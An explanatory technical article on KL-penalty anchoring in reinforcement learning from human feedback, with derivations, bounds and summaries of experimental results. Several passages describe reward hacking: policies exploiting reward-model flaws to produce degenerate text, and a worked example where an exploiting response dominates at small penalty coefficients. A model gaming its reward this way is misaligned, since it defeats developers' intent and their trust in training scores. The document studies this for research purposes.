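# What is given up by keeping a fine-tuned language model close to its base model

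## What does it mean to anchor a fine-tuned model to the model it started from?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text, which produces the base model. Later training stages, called fine-tuning, turn the base model into something that answers questions or follows instructions. In one of these stages, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more probable. Developers often anchor the model during this stage by subtracting a penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the model's behaviour departs from that of a frozen copy of the model they started from.

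### The training pipeline

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, in stages that later work largely kept. They started with pretrained models in the style of GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, which is more next-token training, but on posts with summaries written by people. They then paid people to compare pairs of summaries and used the comparisons to train a reward model, a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer that gives one number per summary. The difference between two summaries' numbers estimates the log odds that a person would prefer the first.

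The last stage was reinforcement learning. The model being trained, now called the policy, wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the policy's parameters to raise its scores. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

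Nobody reads most of what the policy writes during that last stage. Training maximises a proxy reward, the reward model's score, in the hope that it tracks the true reward, which is what the designers want. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that their reward model had limited capacity and was trained on few comparisons, from a narrow range of summaries. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For mathematics and code, developers now often replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, an automatic check such as whether the final answer is correct. Nathan Lambert points out in *Lecture 10* of his RLHF course that the training loop stays the same.

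### The penalised objective

Write π(y|x) for the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x, and ρ(y|x) for the probability under the frozen copy, the reference model. With r for the proxy reward, training tries to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ ρ)

where the average runs over prompts and over the policy's own responses. The coefficient β sets the price of distance, and a larger β holds the policy closer. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

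KL(π ‖ ρ) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of ln[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. One nat means that one of the two probabilities is e (about 2.72) times the other.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. A policy that has moved to 90% A and 10% B is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats, from the reference. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, the objective has the following values.

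| Policy (A / B) | KL in nats | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

With the larger β, moving the last of the probability to A adds more penalty than reward. For any β, the policy with the best trade-off can be computed exactly by multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of reward over β and rescaling. The penalty also depends heavily on the starting probabilities. Had the reference model given A only 1%, the same 90/10 policy would lie 3.82 nats away, about ten times as far. The penalty is small for shifting probability among responses that the reference model already produces often, large for making a rare response common, and infinite for giving any probability to a response that the reference model never produces.

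Language models have too many possible responses to sum over, so practitioners estimate the divergence from samples, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains. The policy writes a response, and both models then compute a probability for each token in it. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio for the whole response is a sum over tokens. Training can therefore apply the penalty one token at a time, whereas the reward model's score usually arrives once, at the end of the response. If the policy gave a token probability 0.6 and the reference model gave it 0.2, the penalty is β × ln 3, or about 1.1β. If the probabilities are swapped, the penalty is negative and the same size. The total penalty can be negative for a single response, but its average over the policy's responses cannot.

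### Where the penalty came from

The idea comes from KL control, a branch of control theory about agents that maximise a reward but are penalised for deviating from some prior behaviour. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a network that composed melodies. After pretraining on 30,000 songs, the network produced melodies in which 63% of the notes belonged to an excessively repeated run. The researchers wrote a reward based on rules of music theory, froze one copy of the network, and trained another on the reward while keeping it close to the frozen copy. The excessive repetition almost disappeared. A comparison model trained on the reward alone drifted until the frozen network assigned its notes an average probability of about 0.026, which Jaques and colleagues equate with random choice among the 38 available actions.

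Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) later applied the penalty to dialogue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They rewarded chatbots for cheerful replies from their human partners, long conversations and asking questions, among other things. Without the penalty, a bot asked a question every turn and padded each turn to the 30-token maximum with phrases such as "where did you say to me?". Bots trained with the penalty wrote plausible sentences and became polite and cheerful. Human raters gave them totals of about 14 to 15 over five seven-point scales, against 11 to 12 for bots trained without it. Compared with the pretrained model, however, they got more positive reactions from users but no better ratings for quality.

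Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to large pretrained language models. In one task, the model had to continue a passage from a book in a positive tone, and in one experiment a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Without the penalty, the policy continued every passage shown in the paper with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier gave a 99.97% probability of being positive. In a version with human judges, they adjusted β during training to hold the policy about 10 nats from the reference model over continuations of 24 tokens. At that distance, a typical continuation was about 22,000 times more probable under the policy than under the reference model, yet the text still read as ordinary, though persistently cheerful, fiction.

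A weak penalty caused a different kind of damage. Stiennon and colleagues let one policy drift around 250 nats from its starting model and got summaries in which an employee "stubbornly postponees" something and the writer ends with "pls halp". The summaries kept the gist of the post, but people preferred the human-written ones, the opposite of what the reward model predicted.

### What the penalty is supposed to do

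Researchers give several reasons for the penalty, often in the same paragraph. The reasons are worth separating, because they would lapse under different conditions.

The penalty for moving away from the base model is part of the definition of the task when it supplies something the designers want but have left out of the reward. Coherent text is the most visible example. Ziegler and colleagues asked their labellers to judge style, and relied on the penalty to keep continuations coherent and on topic.

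The penalty also keeps the policy's outputs close to the kinds of text the reward model was trained to compare. The reward model's scores for very different text are unreliable. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives this as its reason for the penalty, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) likewise presents it as a guard against policies that exploit flaws in the reward model and produce nonsense. A perfect reward would make the penalty unnecessary for this purpose, and there are other remedies for an imperfect one. Ziegler and colleagues also kept collecting comparisons of the policy's latest outputs and retrained the reward model on them. That helped with summaries but took considerable labelling and software work.

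Training would need to protect variety even if the reward were perfect. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe that a policy which only maximises reward should put all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, however good the second-best may be. They favour keeping a full distribution because it lets developers measure the model's uncertainty, and because a model's single most likely output is frequently poor. They concede that there is a case for the opposing view, that a person who asks for a summary wants only one good summary.

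The penalty −β ln(π/ρ) equals β ln ρ − β ln π, so it encourages coherence and variety through separate terms. The first term rewards the policy for text that is probable under the reference model. The second rewards it for spreading its probability widely, which reinforcement learning researchers call an entropy bonus. Ziegler and colleagues tried an entropy bonus alone and again got gibberish, only slightly more varied. In the melody work, the simplest method had only the first term, and its optimal policy always makes the same choice in the same situation.

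The last purpose is to preserve what the model learned earlier. This was the main aim of the melody work, where the reward covered a few rules of composition and the model had to learn everything else from the songs. For large language models, the penalty does not seem to have been enough. The InstructGPT researchers mixed ordinary pretraining updates into reinforcement learning, which Lambert says was to repair losses on public language benchmarks.

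### The anchor is not the step-size limit

PPO has its own limit on how far the policy moves, which is easy to confuse with the anchor. In each round of training, the current policy produces a batch of samples, and the algorithm makes several passes over the batch to update the policy for the next round. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) compares each action's new probability with its probability when the batch was sampled. Once that ratio has moved past 0.8 or 1.2 in the direction that increases expected reward, moving it further does not improve the training objective. This keeps a single noisy batch from badly damaging the policy. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that random behaviour scored 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and a version with no limit averaged −0.39.

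PPO limits how far the model can move in each round of training, but it measures that distance from the model at the start of the round. Small changes can therefore add up, and PPO's limit alone doesn't cap the total distance from the original model. Ziegler and colleagues were using PPO when the policy they trained without a penalty for moving away from the original model ended up producing gibberish.

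The term "KL penalty" is used both for the anchor and for a penalty on drift from a more recent policy. Schulman and colleagues also tested a variant with a "KL penalty" and a coefficient β that penalises divergence from the previous round's policy, and *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) uses the same words and symbol in the same sense. Lambert reports that several 2026 recipes for tool-using models, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no penalty towards a reference model and control only the drift from the policy that generated the samples. Training described as "KL-regularised" may therefore have had no anchor. From here on, "KL penalty" means the anchor.

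### Which model is the reference?

The penalty usually keeps a model close to a supervised fine-tuned model, although people often describe it as keeping the model close to its base model. Stiennon and colleagues and the InstructGPT researchers both measured divergence from their supervised fine-tuned models, and the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) still describes this as the standard recipe. But Ziegler and colleagues used pretrained GPT-2 for most of their summarisation runs, and a version with extra training on books for the style tasks. Some recent reasoning runs also apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, though the one that Lambert shows had β set to zero, so it had no penalty.

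The flaws that the penalty could preserve depend on whether the reference model is the base model or a supervised fine-tuned version of it. A policy at zero distance from a supervised reference model behaves like that model and shares any faults it picked up from human demonstrations. If supervised fine-tuning removed a fault of the base model, the penalty does not pull the policy back towards that fault.

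A small comparison by Ziegler and colleagues shows how much the starting point can matter. They checked 30 Reddit summaries from each of several models for statements that the post did not support. Reinforcement learning from the pretrained model raised the number of accurate summaries from 6 to 26, mostly because the policy learned to copy whole sentences. Reinforcement learning from the supervised model, which paraphrased and often mixed up names, raised the number only from 8 to 11. The starting weights and the reference model changed together, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference the penalty caused.

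Critics say that penalizing a policy for moving away from its reference model limits how much it can improve. They also argue that the penalty preserves the reference model's flaws, because it penalizes unlearning a fault just as it penalizes acquiring one. Their third objection is that it may only delay exploitation of the proxy reward, so that a policy with enough training or a clever enough exploit still gets there. How serious these problems are affects whether a developer should treat the penalty as a safety mechanism, which could support a claim that a model will behave acceptably, or as another training setting to adjust for the best score and drop when it gets in the way.

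## What would the anchored model do if training worked perfectly?

The penalised objective has an exact solution, the tilted distribution. Training would reach it if the network could represent any distribution over responses and the optimiser always found the best one. Real training meets neither condition, but the solution shows the combined effect of the reward and the penalty without any failure of optimisation.

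### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt and leave x out of the notation. The objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / ρ(y)]

with both sums running over all responses. Since r equals β ln exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

−β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This is almost β times a KL divergence with a minus sign in front. The one obstacle is that the numbers ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it, which gives a proper probability distribution:

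p*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective is then

β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ p*)

The policy does not affect the first term. A KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the objective reaches its maximum only at π = p*. Dymetman (2026) proves the result this way in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula by calculus, setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero while holding the total probability at 1.

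In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, the optimal policy at β = 1 gives A a probability of 73%. It scores 0.62 on the objective, higher than the 90/10 policy's 0.53.

### The reference model as a prior

Bayes' rule updates a prior probability by multiplying it by a factor for how well each possibility fits the evidence, then rescaling. Korbak and colleagues point out that p* has the same form. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the factor for the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. The last line of the derivation also shows that raising the penalised objective is the same as reducing the policy's divergence from the posterior. Statisticians call this variational inference, and use it when they cannot compute a posterior directly.

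The Bayesian reading is useful in practice because it separates choosing a target from approximating it. A reward that misses what people want produces a bad target, which better optimisation will not fix, while poor optimisation can miss even a good target. Reinforcement learning is only one way to approximate the target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does it without policy training, by drawing 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and reweighting them by the exponential of their reward. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), applies the idea earlier, by conditioning models on preference scores during pretraining.

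The analogy is weakest in treating the reward as evidence. A reward is not an observation of anything, and the Bayesian reading does not fix β, which sets how heavily the reward counts. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers limited guidance on such settings. A more serious problem for anyone who hopes the prior will protect against a faulty reward is that the factor exp(r/β) does not discount unreliable scores. A statistician who knew that an instrument misread unusual samples would discount its readings on those samples, but here a response that scores 3 by exploiting a flaw in the reward model gets the same boost as one that deserves a 3.

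### What the formula allows and forbids

Divide the optimal probabilities of two responses, and Z cancels:

p*(y) / p*(y′) = [ρ(y) / ρ(y′)] × exp[(r(y) − r(y′))/β]

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, and the responses keep the same proportions they had in the reference model, whatever the value of β. If the reference model produces one correct proof 50 times as often as another with the same reward, the optimal model does too. It also keeps any other bias between responses that have equal rewards.

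When a verifiable reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, all correct responses score the same. Dymetman shows that as β shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference model conditioned on the response being correct. A developer could get the same distribution by sampling from the reference model and discarding the wrong answers. *SAGE* (2026) treats this as a defect because rare lines of reasoning stay neglected even when they lead to correct answers.

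When two responses have different rewards, a small β magnifies the difference. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds between them by about 150. GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the objective itself causes a loss of diversity, whichever algorithm optimises it, and they rescale the rewards to spread probability over all the high-reward responses. Dymetman attributes more of the loss to training, because the ideal target keeps all the variety that the reference model had among correct answers. Both can be right, since a target that inherits a 50-to-1 preference from the reference model is already narrow, and training may narrow it further.

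The formula also implies that no response's probability can grow or shrink by a factor of more than exp(reward range/β). This is because Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so it lies between the values of exp(r/β) for the lowest and highest rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible factor is about 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

The penalty limits how far a response's probability can fall, as well as how far it can rise. Suppose that the reference model gives a harmful response 1% of the time, and that the reward is 0 for that response and 1 for everything else. At β = 1, the optimal model still gives the harmful response 0.37% of the time. At β = 0.1, it does so about once in two million responses, and the probability never reaches zero at any positive β. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that raising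 a response's probability from zero to a tiny amount always reduces the penalty by more than it can reduce the reward.

Both limits depend on the range of the reward, and a learned reward model's scores can fall outside 0 to 1. A designer who could choose any reward could reach almost any target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the reward corrects the reference's errors, with positive values for outputs the reference produces too rarely and negative values for those it produces too often. The optimum then matches the desired distribution exactly.

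The penalty is infinite for any response to which the reference model gives zero probability, so such responses stay impossible whatever their reward. Strictly speaking, this rules out nothing, because a standard language model gives every sequence of tokens some positive probability. In practice, though, a very small probability has almost the same effect as zero. With β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, a response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ can rise only to about 10⁻³⁶, which is still so unlikely that nobody will ever see it.

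It is hard to tell from β alone how far the optimum will move, because the same β sets different targets for different starting models. Dymetman calculates that 90% of the optimal policy's responses would be correct at β = 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and at β = 0.45 if it is right half the time.

### The same formula produces the gain and the collapse

Suppose, for example, that a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives an ordinary response with probability 0.90, an excellent one with probability 0.099, and one that exploits a flaw in the reward with probability 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 3, and their true values are 0, 1 and −1, so the proxy is correct for the first two and far too high for the third.

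| Policy | Ordinary | Excellent | Exploiting | Average proxy reward | Average true value | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.098 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.757 | 0.226 | 0.017 | 0.28 | 0.209 | 0.10 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.442 | 0.359 | 0.198 | 0.95 | 0.161 | 1.2 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 0.005 | 0.032 | 0.963 | 2.92 | −0.93 | 6.6 |

At β = 1, the anchored model is clearly better than its reference. The excellent response is more than twice as common, and the true value has doubled. The exploiting response is 17 times as common, but still rare enough to do little damage. At β = 0.5 it makes up a fifth of the responses, and at β = 0.25 nearly all of them. The proxy reward keeps rising as β falls.

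The same mechanism produces both the improvement and the collapse. As β decreases, the true value peaks at about 0.25, near β = 0.67, and falls below zero near β = 0.44, where the exploiting response becomes as likely as the excellent one. The exploiting response starts out 99 times rarer, but its reward is 2 higher, so it overtakes once exp(2/β) exceeds 99. A developer who could see only the proxy reward could not tell which side of the peak a given β was on.

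No value of β produces a policy that always gives the excellent response, because the exploiting response has a higher proxy reward. Such a policy would be only 2.3 nats from the reference, much closer than the collapsed policy at 6.6 nats, so distance isn't what keeps the model from doing well here.

### Short training resembles a larger β

The optimum depends on every possible response, including those never sampled, but training works from samples and usually stops early. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) shows that under natural policy gradient, an idealised version of reinforcement learning, a policy trained with a right-or-wrong reward passes through a series of tilted distributions, and the exponent on the reward grows in proportion to training time. A policy stopped early is therefore still a tilted distribution, but for a larger β. In the paper's numerical checks, group relative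 policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that is common in training on verifiable rewards, stays very close to the same path.

Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, measured the effect in a real language model, Qwen3.5-9B. In one task, the model chose which of seven safety tests an agent should run next. In the other, it chose the next checkpoint in a physics problem from four options. Each choice had a fixed reward, and there were few enough options that the researchers could estimate every probability directly by drawing 4,096 samples from each starting point.

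Training ran for eight rounds of four steps with a coefficient β of 0.375, and the latest model became the new reference after every round. If each round had reached its optimum, the eight tilts would have combined into one with β = 0.047. The trained models behaved as though β were about 0.14 in the first task and 0.16 in the second, so they had moved roughly a third as far as the optimum, measured by 1/β.

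After Song and Zhu corrected for this with one fitted number per task, the formula's predictions of how each probability would change correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 and 0.89. Those are good results for a formula that uses only the initial model's probabilities and the rewards, though choosing among a handful of options is much simpler than writing an essay. The discrepancy in β was consistent with insufficient training. It nearly vanished for coefficients of 1.5 and above, where the target is closer to the initial model, and when the researchers raised the learning rate times the number of steps eightfold.

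### Sampling and shared weights

Sampling adds a different kind of error. Song and Zhu drew 64 responses from each starting point at every step. In the three-response example, the exploiting response would appear in only about 6% of batches of that size at the start of training. Until it appears, there is no direct evidence of its reward to train on, however high a probability the formula gives it.

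The derivation assumes that the probability of each response to each prompt can change independently, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them, so an update that promotes one response also changes others. The network may also be unable to represent the target. Dymetman gives a small example of this, in which the reward accepts only the nine of 27 possible three-token sequences whose first and last tokens match. The policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so it cannot use the first token when choosing the last.

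Exact gradient ascent put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token at β = 0.2, and 97% on just one of them at β = 0.1. At small β, the formula approaches the reference model conditioned on being correct, which would give about half its probability to the six sequences that training left with almost none. Other policies of the same restricted type were much closer to that distribution, but they produced more wrong answers, and with a small β the objective penalizes wrong answers far more than lost variety.

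Dymetman then removed the restriction, so the policy could represent the target perfectly. Training still collapsed at small β, because the steep early gains in correctness drew the policy towards a few sequences before it could spread out. Starting from the solution for a moderate β made the collapse much milder. He calls his general argument a qualitative prediction, and results from a model with 27 outputs cannot show how large the effect is in a language model.

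### Do trained models keep the reference proportions?

The prediction about equal rewards is the easiest to test because it has no free parameter. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) pretrained four-layer transformers on synthetic sequences, then rewarded them for choosing a token from the correct class. Tokens in the same class earned the same reward, but the pretrained model gave them different probabilities depending on the preceding tokens. Li and colleagues compared the log-odds between such tokens before and after the reward training. If the formula holds, plotting the log-odds after training against those before gives a line with slope 1.

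With β at 0.04 or more, the slopes were between 0.93 and 1.02 under three training methods. Without the penalty, the small transformers converged on one token per class regardless of context. Under GRPO, the behaviour changed somewhere between β = 0.003 and β = 0.02. Li and colleagues place that interval inside the range of current recipes, most of which set β to zero.

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with two pretrained language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, which read a stream of letters and had to pick the next one. The anchored models first exaggerated the reference model's preferences among equally rewarded letters and then returned to them. The return took up to 1,000 steps at β = 0.3 or above. At β = 0.04, the researchers continued only one run, which returned within 10,000 steps. A developer who stopped such a run early could therefore end up with a model more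 lopsided than either its reference or its theoretical optimum. Without the penalty, the log-odds grew ten- to twentyfold, the opposite of what had happened in the small transformers. The researchers do not know why the results differed.

The small transformers also departed from the formula at low β in how strongly they favoured the correct class. Under the formula, that preference grows without limit as β falls. The networks' preference matched the formula down to about β = 0.1, but at smaller values it grew only until the reward stopped improving. All of these tests involved a single choice of token, and Li and colleagues note that nobody has measured the size of the effects in training on natural tasks. The formula seems to be a good guide to trained behaviour when β is moderate and training is long. At the small values of β that many developers now use, the model may never get near the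 behaviour the formula describes.

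## How much can behaviour improve within a given distance?

The tilted distribution is the best policy for a given β. A developer deciding whether the penalty is worth having may care more about how far the average reward can rise if the policy stays within K nats of its reference model. When rewards are roughly normally distributed, the largest possible gain grows only with the square root of K. When the reward is pass or fail, the largest possible gain depends mostly on how often the reference model already succeeds.

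### The square-root ceiling

The derivation of the tilted distribution showed that no policy can score more than β ln Z on the penalised objective. Rearranged, this gives

average reward under π ≤ β × KL(π ‖ ρ) + β ln Z

where Z is still the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. The inequality holds for every policy and every positive β, whether or not anyone trained with that β, so a proof can use whichever β makes the right-hand side smallest.

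Suppose that the reference model's responses to a prompt have normally distributed rewards, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then ln Z is μ/β + σ²/(2β²), a standard result for the normal distribution. For a policy within K nats, the inequality becomes

gain over the reference ≤ βK + σ²/(2β)

The right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K), where the two terms are equal and add up to σ√(2K).

Some policies reach this ceiling exactly. For example, tilting a normal distribution raises its mean by σ²/β without changing its shape, and moves it σ²/(2β²) nats from the original. Halving β therefore doubles the gain and quadruples the distance.

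A distance of 2 nats allows a gain of 2σ, which makes the average response about as good as the top 1 in 44 responses from the reference model. A distance of 10 nats allows a gain of about 4.5σ, which makes the average response as good as roughly the top 1 in 260,000.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the bound also holds for rewards that are not normally distributed, provided their tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's (sub-Gaussian). Heavier-tailed rewards can exceed the bound. Mroueh also points out that the bound depends only on the rewards of the reference model's responses, so a better training algorithm cannot raise it. If those responses are all about equally good, σ is small and a model kept close to the reference can improve only a little.

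The same argument, applied to the negative of the reward, limits how far the average reward can fall. This is the best mathematical case for the penalty as a protection, because the limit holds even for the true reward, which nobody can measure, provided that its lower tail is light enough. But the limit loosens as the distance grows, and a policy 10 nats from its reference could be 4.5σ worse on what the designers want.

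### A check against best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling improves responses without any training. It draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. To find its distance from the reference, rank all possible responses by reward and give each a quantile u between 0 and 1. A single draw has a uniformly distributed quantile, while the best of n draws has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) over the winning responses. Since ln u averages −1/n for the best of n draws, the result is

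KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For normally distributed rewards, the average of the highest of n draws is also known, so the gain can be set against the ceiling.

| n | Distance in nats | Gain from best-of-n | Ceiling at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51σ | 2.69σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ |

Best-of-16 gets 92% of the largest gain possible at its distance from the base model. Reaching a distance of 10 nats by the same method would take about 60,000 draws per prompt.

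*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that the distance formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is accurate when the reference model is unlikely to produce the same response twice in n draws. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the error for n = 16 is at most 0.0005 nats. The formula badly overestimates the distance when there are few distinct responses. In the paper's example, the reference model gives two responses with equal probability, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The true distance never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

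### How much distance can preference data support?

Approaching the ceiling on the true reward requires information about which responses are good, which developers usually buy as comparisons between pairs of responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias, shows that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true reward grows as √min(K, log M).

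The proof uses a simplified model in which every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are suitable answers to any given prompt. The M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so at most about 2pM of them are suitable for a new prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the comparisons carry no information about any other response. The best of m normally distributed rewards averages at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean, so even perfect use of the data cannot raise the average reward by more than about σ√(2 ln 2pM).

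Moving further than about log M from the reference model brings no improvement, for a related reason. If m candidates are equally likely under the reference model, a policy that always chooses one of them is ln m nats away, so a policy at that distance can already give the best-looking candidate every time. Moving further only shifts probability towards responses that the data gave no reason to prefer, and with an imperfect proxy reward this may lower the true reward.

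Extra data raises the theoretical limit slowly because the limit depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If p were 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the limit by 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judges. They used it to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 user prompts, then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on subsets of the labels. They optimised against each proxy, by best-of-n and by tilting, and recorded the highest average score that the large model gave at any strength of optimisation. With accurate labels, a curve in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 72% to 80% for a curve in √M. With noisy labels, about a third of which were flipped, the √log M curve explained about 95% to 96%.

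There is therefore good evidence that returns to data are roughly logarithmic, at least with a model as the judge. The evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, a curve in plain log M fits almost as well with accurate labels (99.0% against 99.2%) and slightly better with noisy ones. The experiment also provides better evidence about the height of the peak than about how far a policy should move to reach it. Best-of-n stopped at 8,192 draws, or 8 nats, while the logarithm of 300,000 is 12.6. To set a KL budget from the theory, a developer would also need to know p, which depends on how well comparisons on some prompts generalise to others.

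### Pass/fail rewards

A pass/fail reward is far from normally distributed when success is rare. If the reference model succeeds 1% of the time, its rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.1, and each success is about ten standard deviations above the mean. The square-root formula would greatly underestimate the possible improvement if used with that standard deviation.

An exact calculation is easy. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the divergence into a part for the overall success rate, a part for the proportions among correct responses and a part for the proportions among incorrect ones. The cheapest way to improve leaves both sets of proportions alone. Raising the success rate from q to s then costs

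s ln(s/q) + (1 − s) ln[(1 − s)/(1 − q)]

Under the penalty, the tilted distribution adds 1/β to the log odds of success. The table applies both formulas.

| Success rate of the reference model | Nats needed to reach 90% | β at which the optimum is 90% | Optimal success rate at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 | 0.23 | 99.96% |
| 1% | 3.8 | 0.15 | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 5.9 | 0.11 | 95.7% |
| One in a million | 12.1 | 0.062 | 2.2% |

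Raising the rate of a desired behaviour from 1% to 90% takes under 4 nats. If the behaviour starts out ten times rarer, reaching 90% takes only about 2 nats more. So a model can become much more useful while staying close to the reference model, as long as the reference model already does the right thing occasionally.

At β = 0.1, the penalty barely lowers the optimal success rate on problems that the reference model solves one time in a hundred, but it rules out reliable success on one-in-a-million problems. At β = 0.04, the optimal success rate is above 99.9% even on one-in-a-million problems. Slow progress on them is then probably due to sampling rather than the penalty, since with 16 responses per prompt only about one group in 62,500 would contain a success.

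### What the penalty costs in practice

By these formulas, a penalty with β = 0.04 should reduce the gain on automatically checked mathematics problems very little. In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured a large reduction. They trained two Qwen2.5 base models on MATH, a set of competition problems, using GRPO and two of its variants. They ran each method with β = 0.04 and again without a penalty. The table gives their results for GRPO. The mathematics scores count a problem as solved if any of four attempts is correct. TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy, and SelfAware tests factual recall and whether the model recognises unanswerable questions. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's accuracy and its confidence, which is judged by how often its repeated answers agree.

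| Model | MATH | GSM8K (easier problems) | TruthfulQA | SelfAware | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, base model | 41.0% | 79.1% | 48.9% | 37.2% | 0.102 |
| 3B, no penalty | 61.0% | 85.4% | 35.0% | 24.9% | 0.210 |
| 3B, β = 0.04 | 51.0% | 81.8% | 48.0% | 35.1% | 0.125 |
| 7B, base model | 49.8% | 85.4% | 56.4% | 51.2% | 0.089 |
| 7B, no penalty | 72.4% | 90.5% | 41.2% | 35.3% | 0.145 |
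| 7B, β = 0.04 | 60.2% | 87.0% | 57.6% | 49.1% | 0.095 |

Across both sizes and all three algorithms, the penalised models scored 9 to 12.5 points lower on MATH than the unpenalised ones, keeping 46% to 64% of their improvement over the base model. But the penalised models stayed within about 2 points of the base model on TruthfulQA, while the unpenalised models lost 14 to 18 points. The penalised version could easily be the better product if it will answer factual questions as well as solve equations.

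Li, Cao and colleagues got a better trade-off with a modified penalty, which compares the policy with a blend of 80% policy and 20% reference model. This limits the penalty for making any token more probable, but still heavily penalises making one much less probable. With GRPO at 3B, it brought MATH back up to 60.0%, and TruthfulQA fell only to 46.5%. Most of the ordinary penalty's reduction in MATH had therefore come with very little gain in factual accuracy.

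Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, varied the penalty coefficient β. They trained a 0.76-billion-parameter model from scratch, then gave it reinforcement learning on about 12,000 mathematics problems with β at 0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. They measured forgetting by the model's prediction loss on held-out text like that in the last part of its earlier training. Without the penalty, average accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks rose from 12.2% to 24.8%, and the held-out loss rose by 0.074 nats per token from 1.435. Stronger penalties kept the loss lower, but β = 0.1 also cut mathematics accuracy substantially, along with coverage, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in many attempts.

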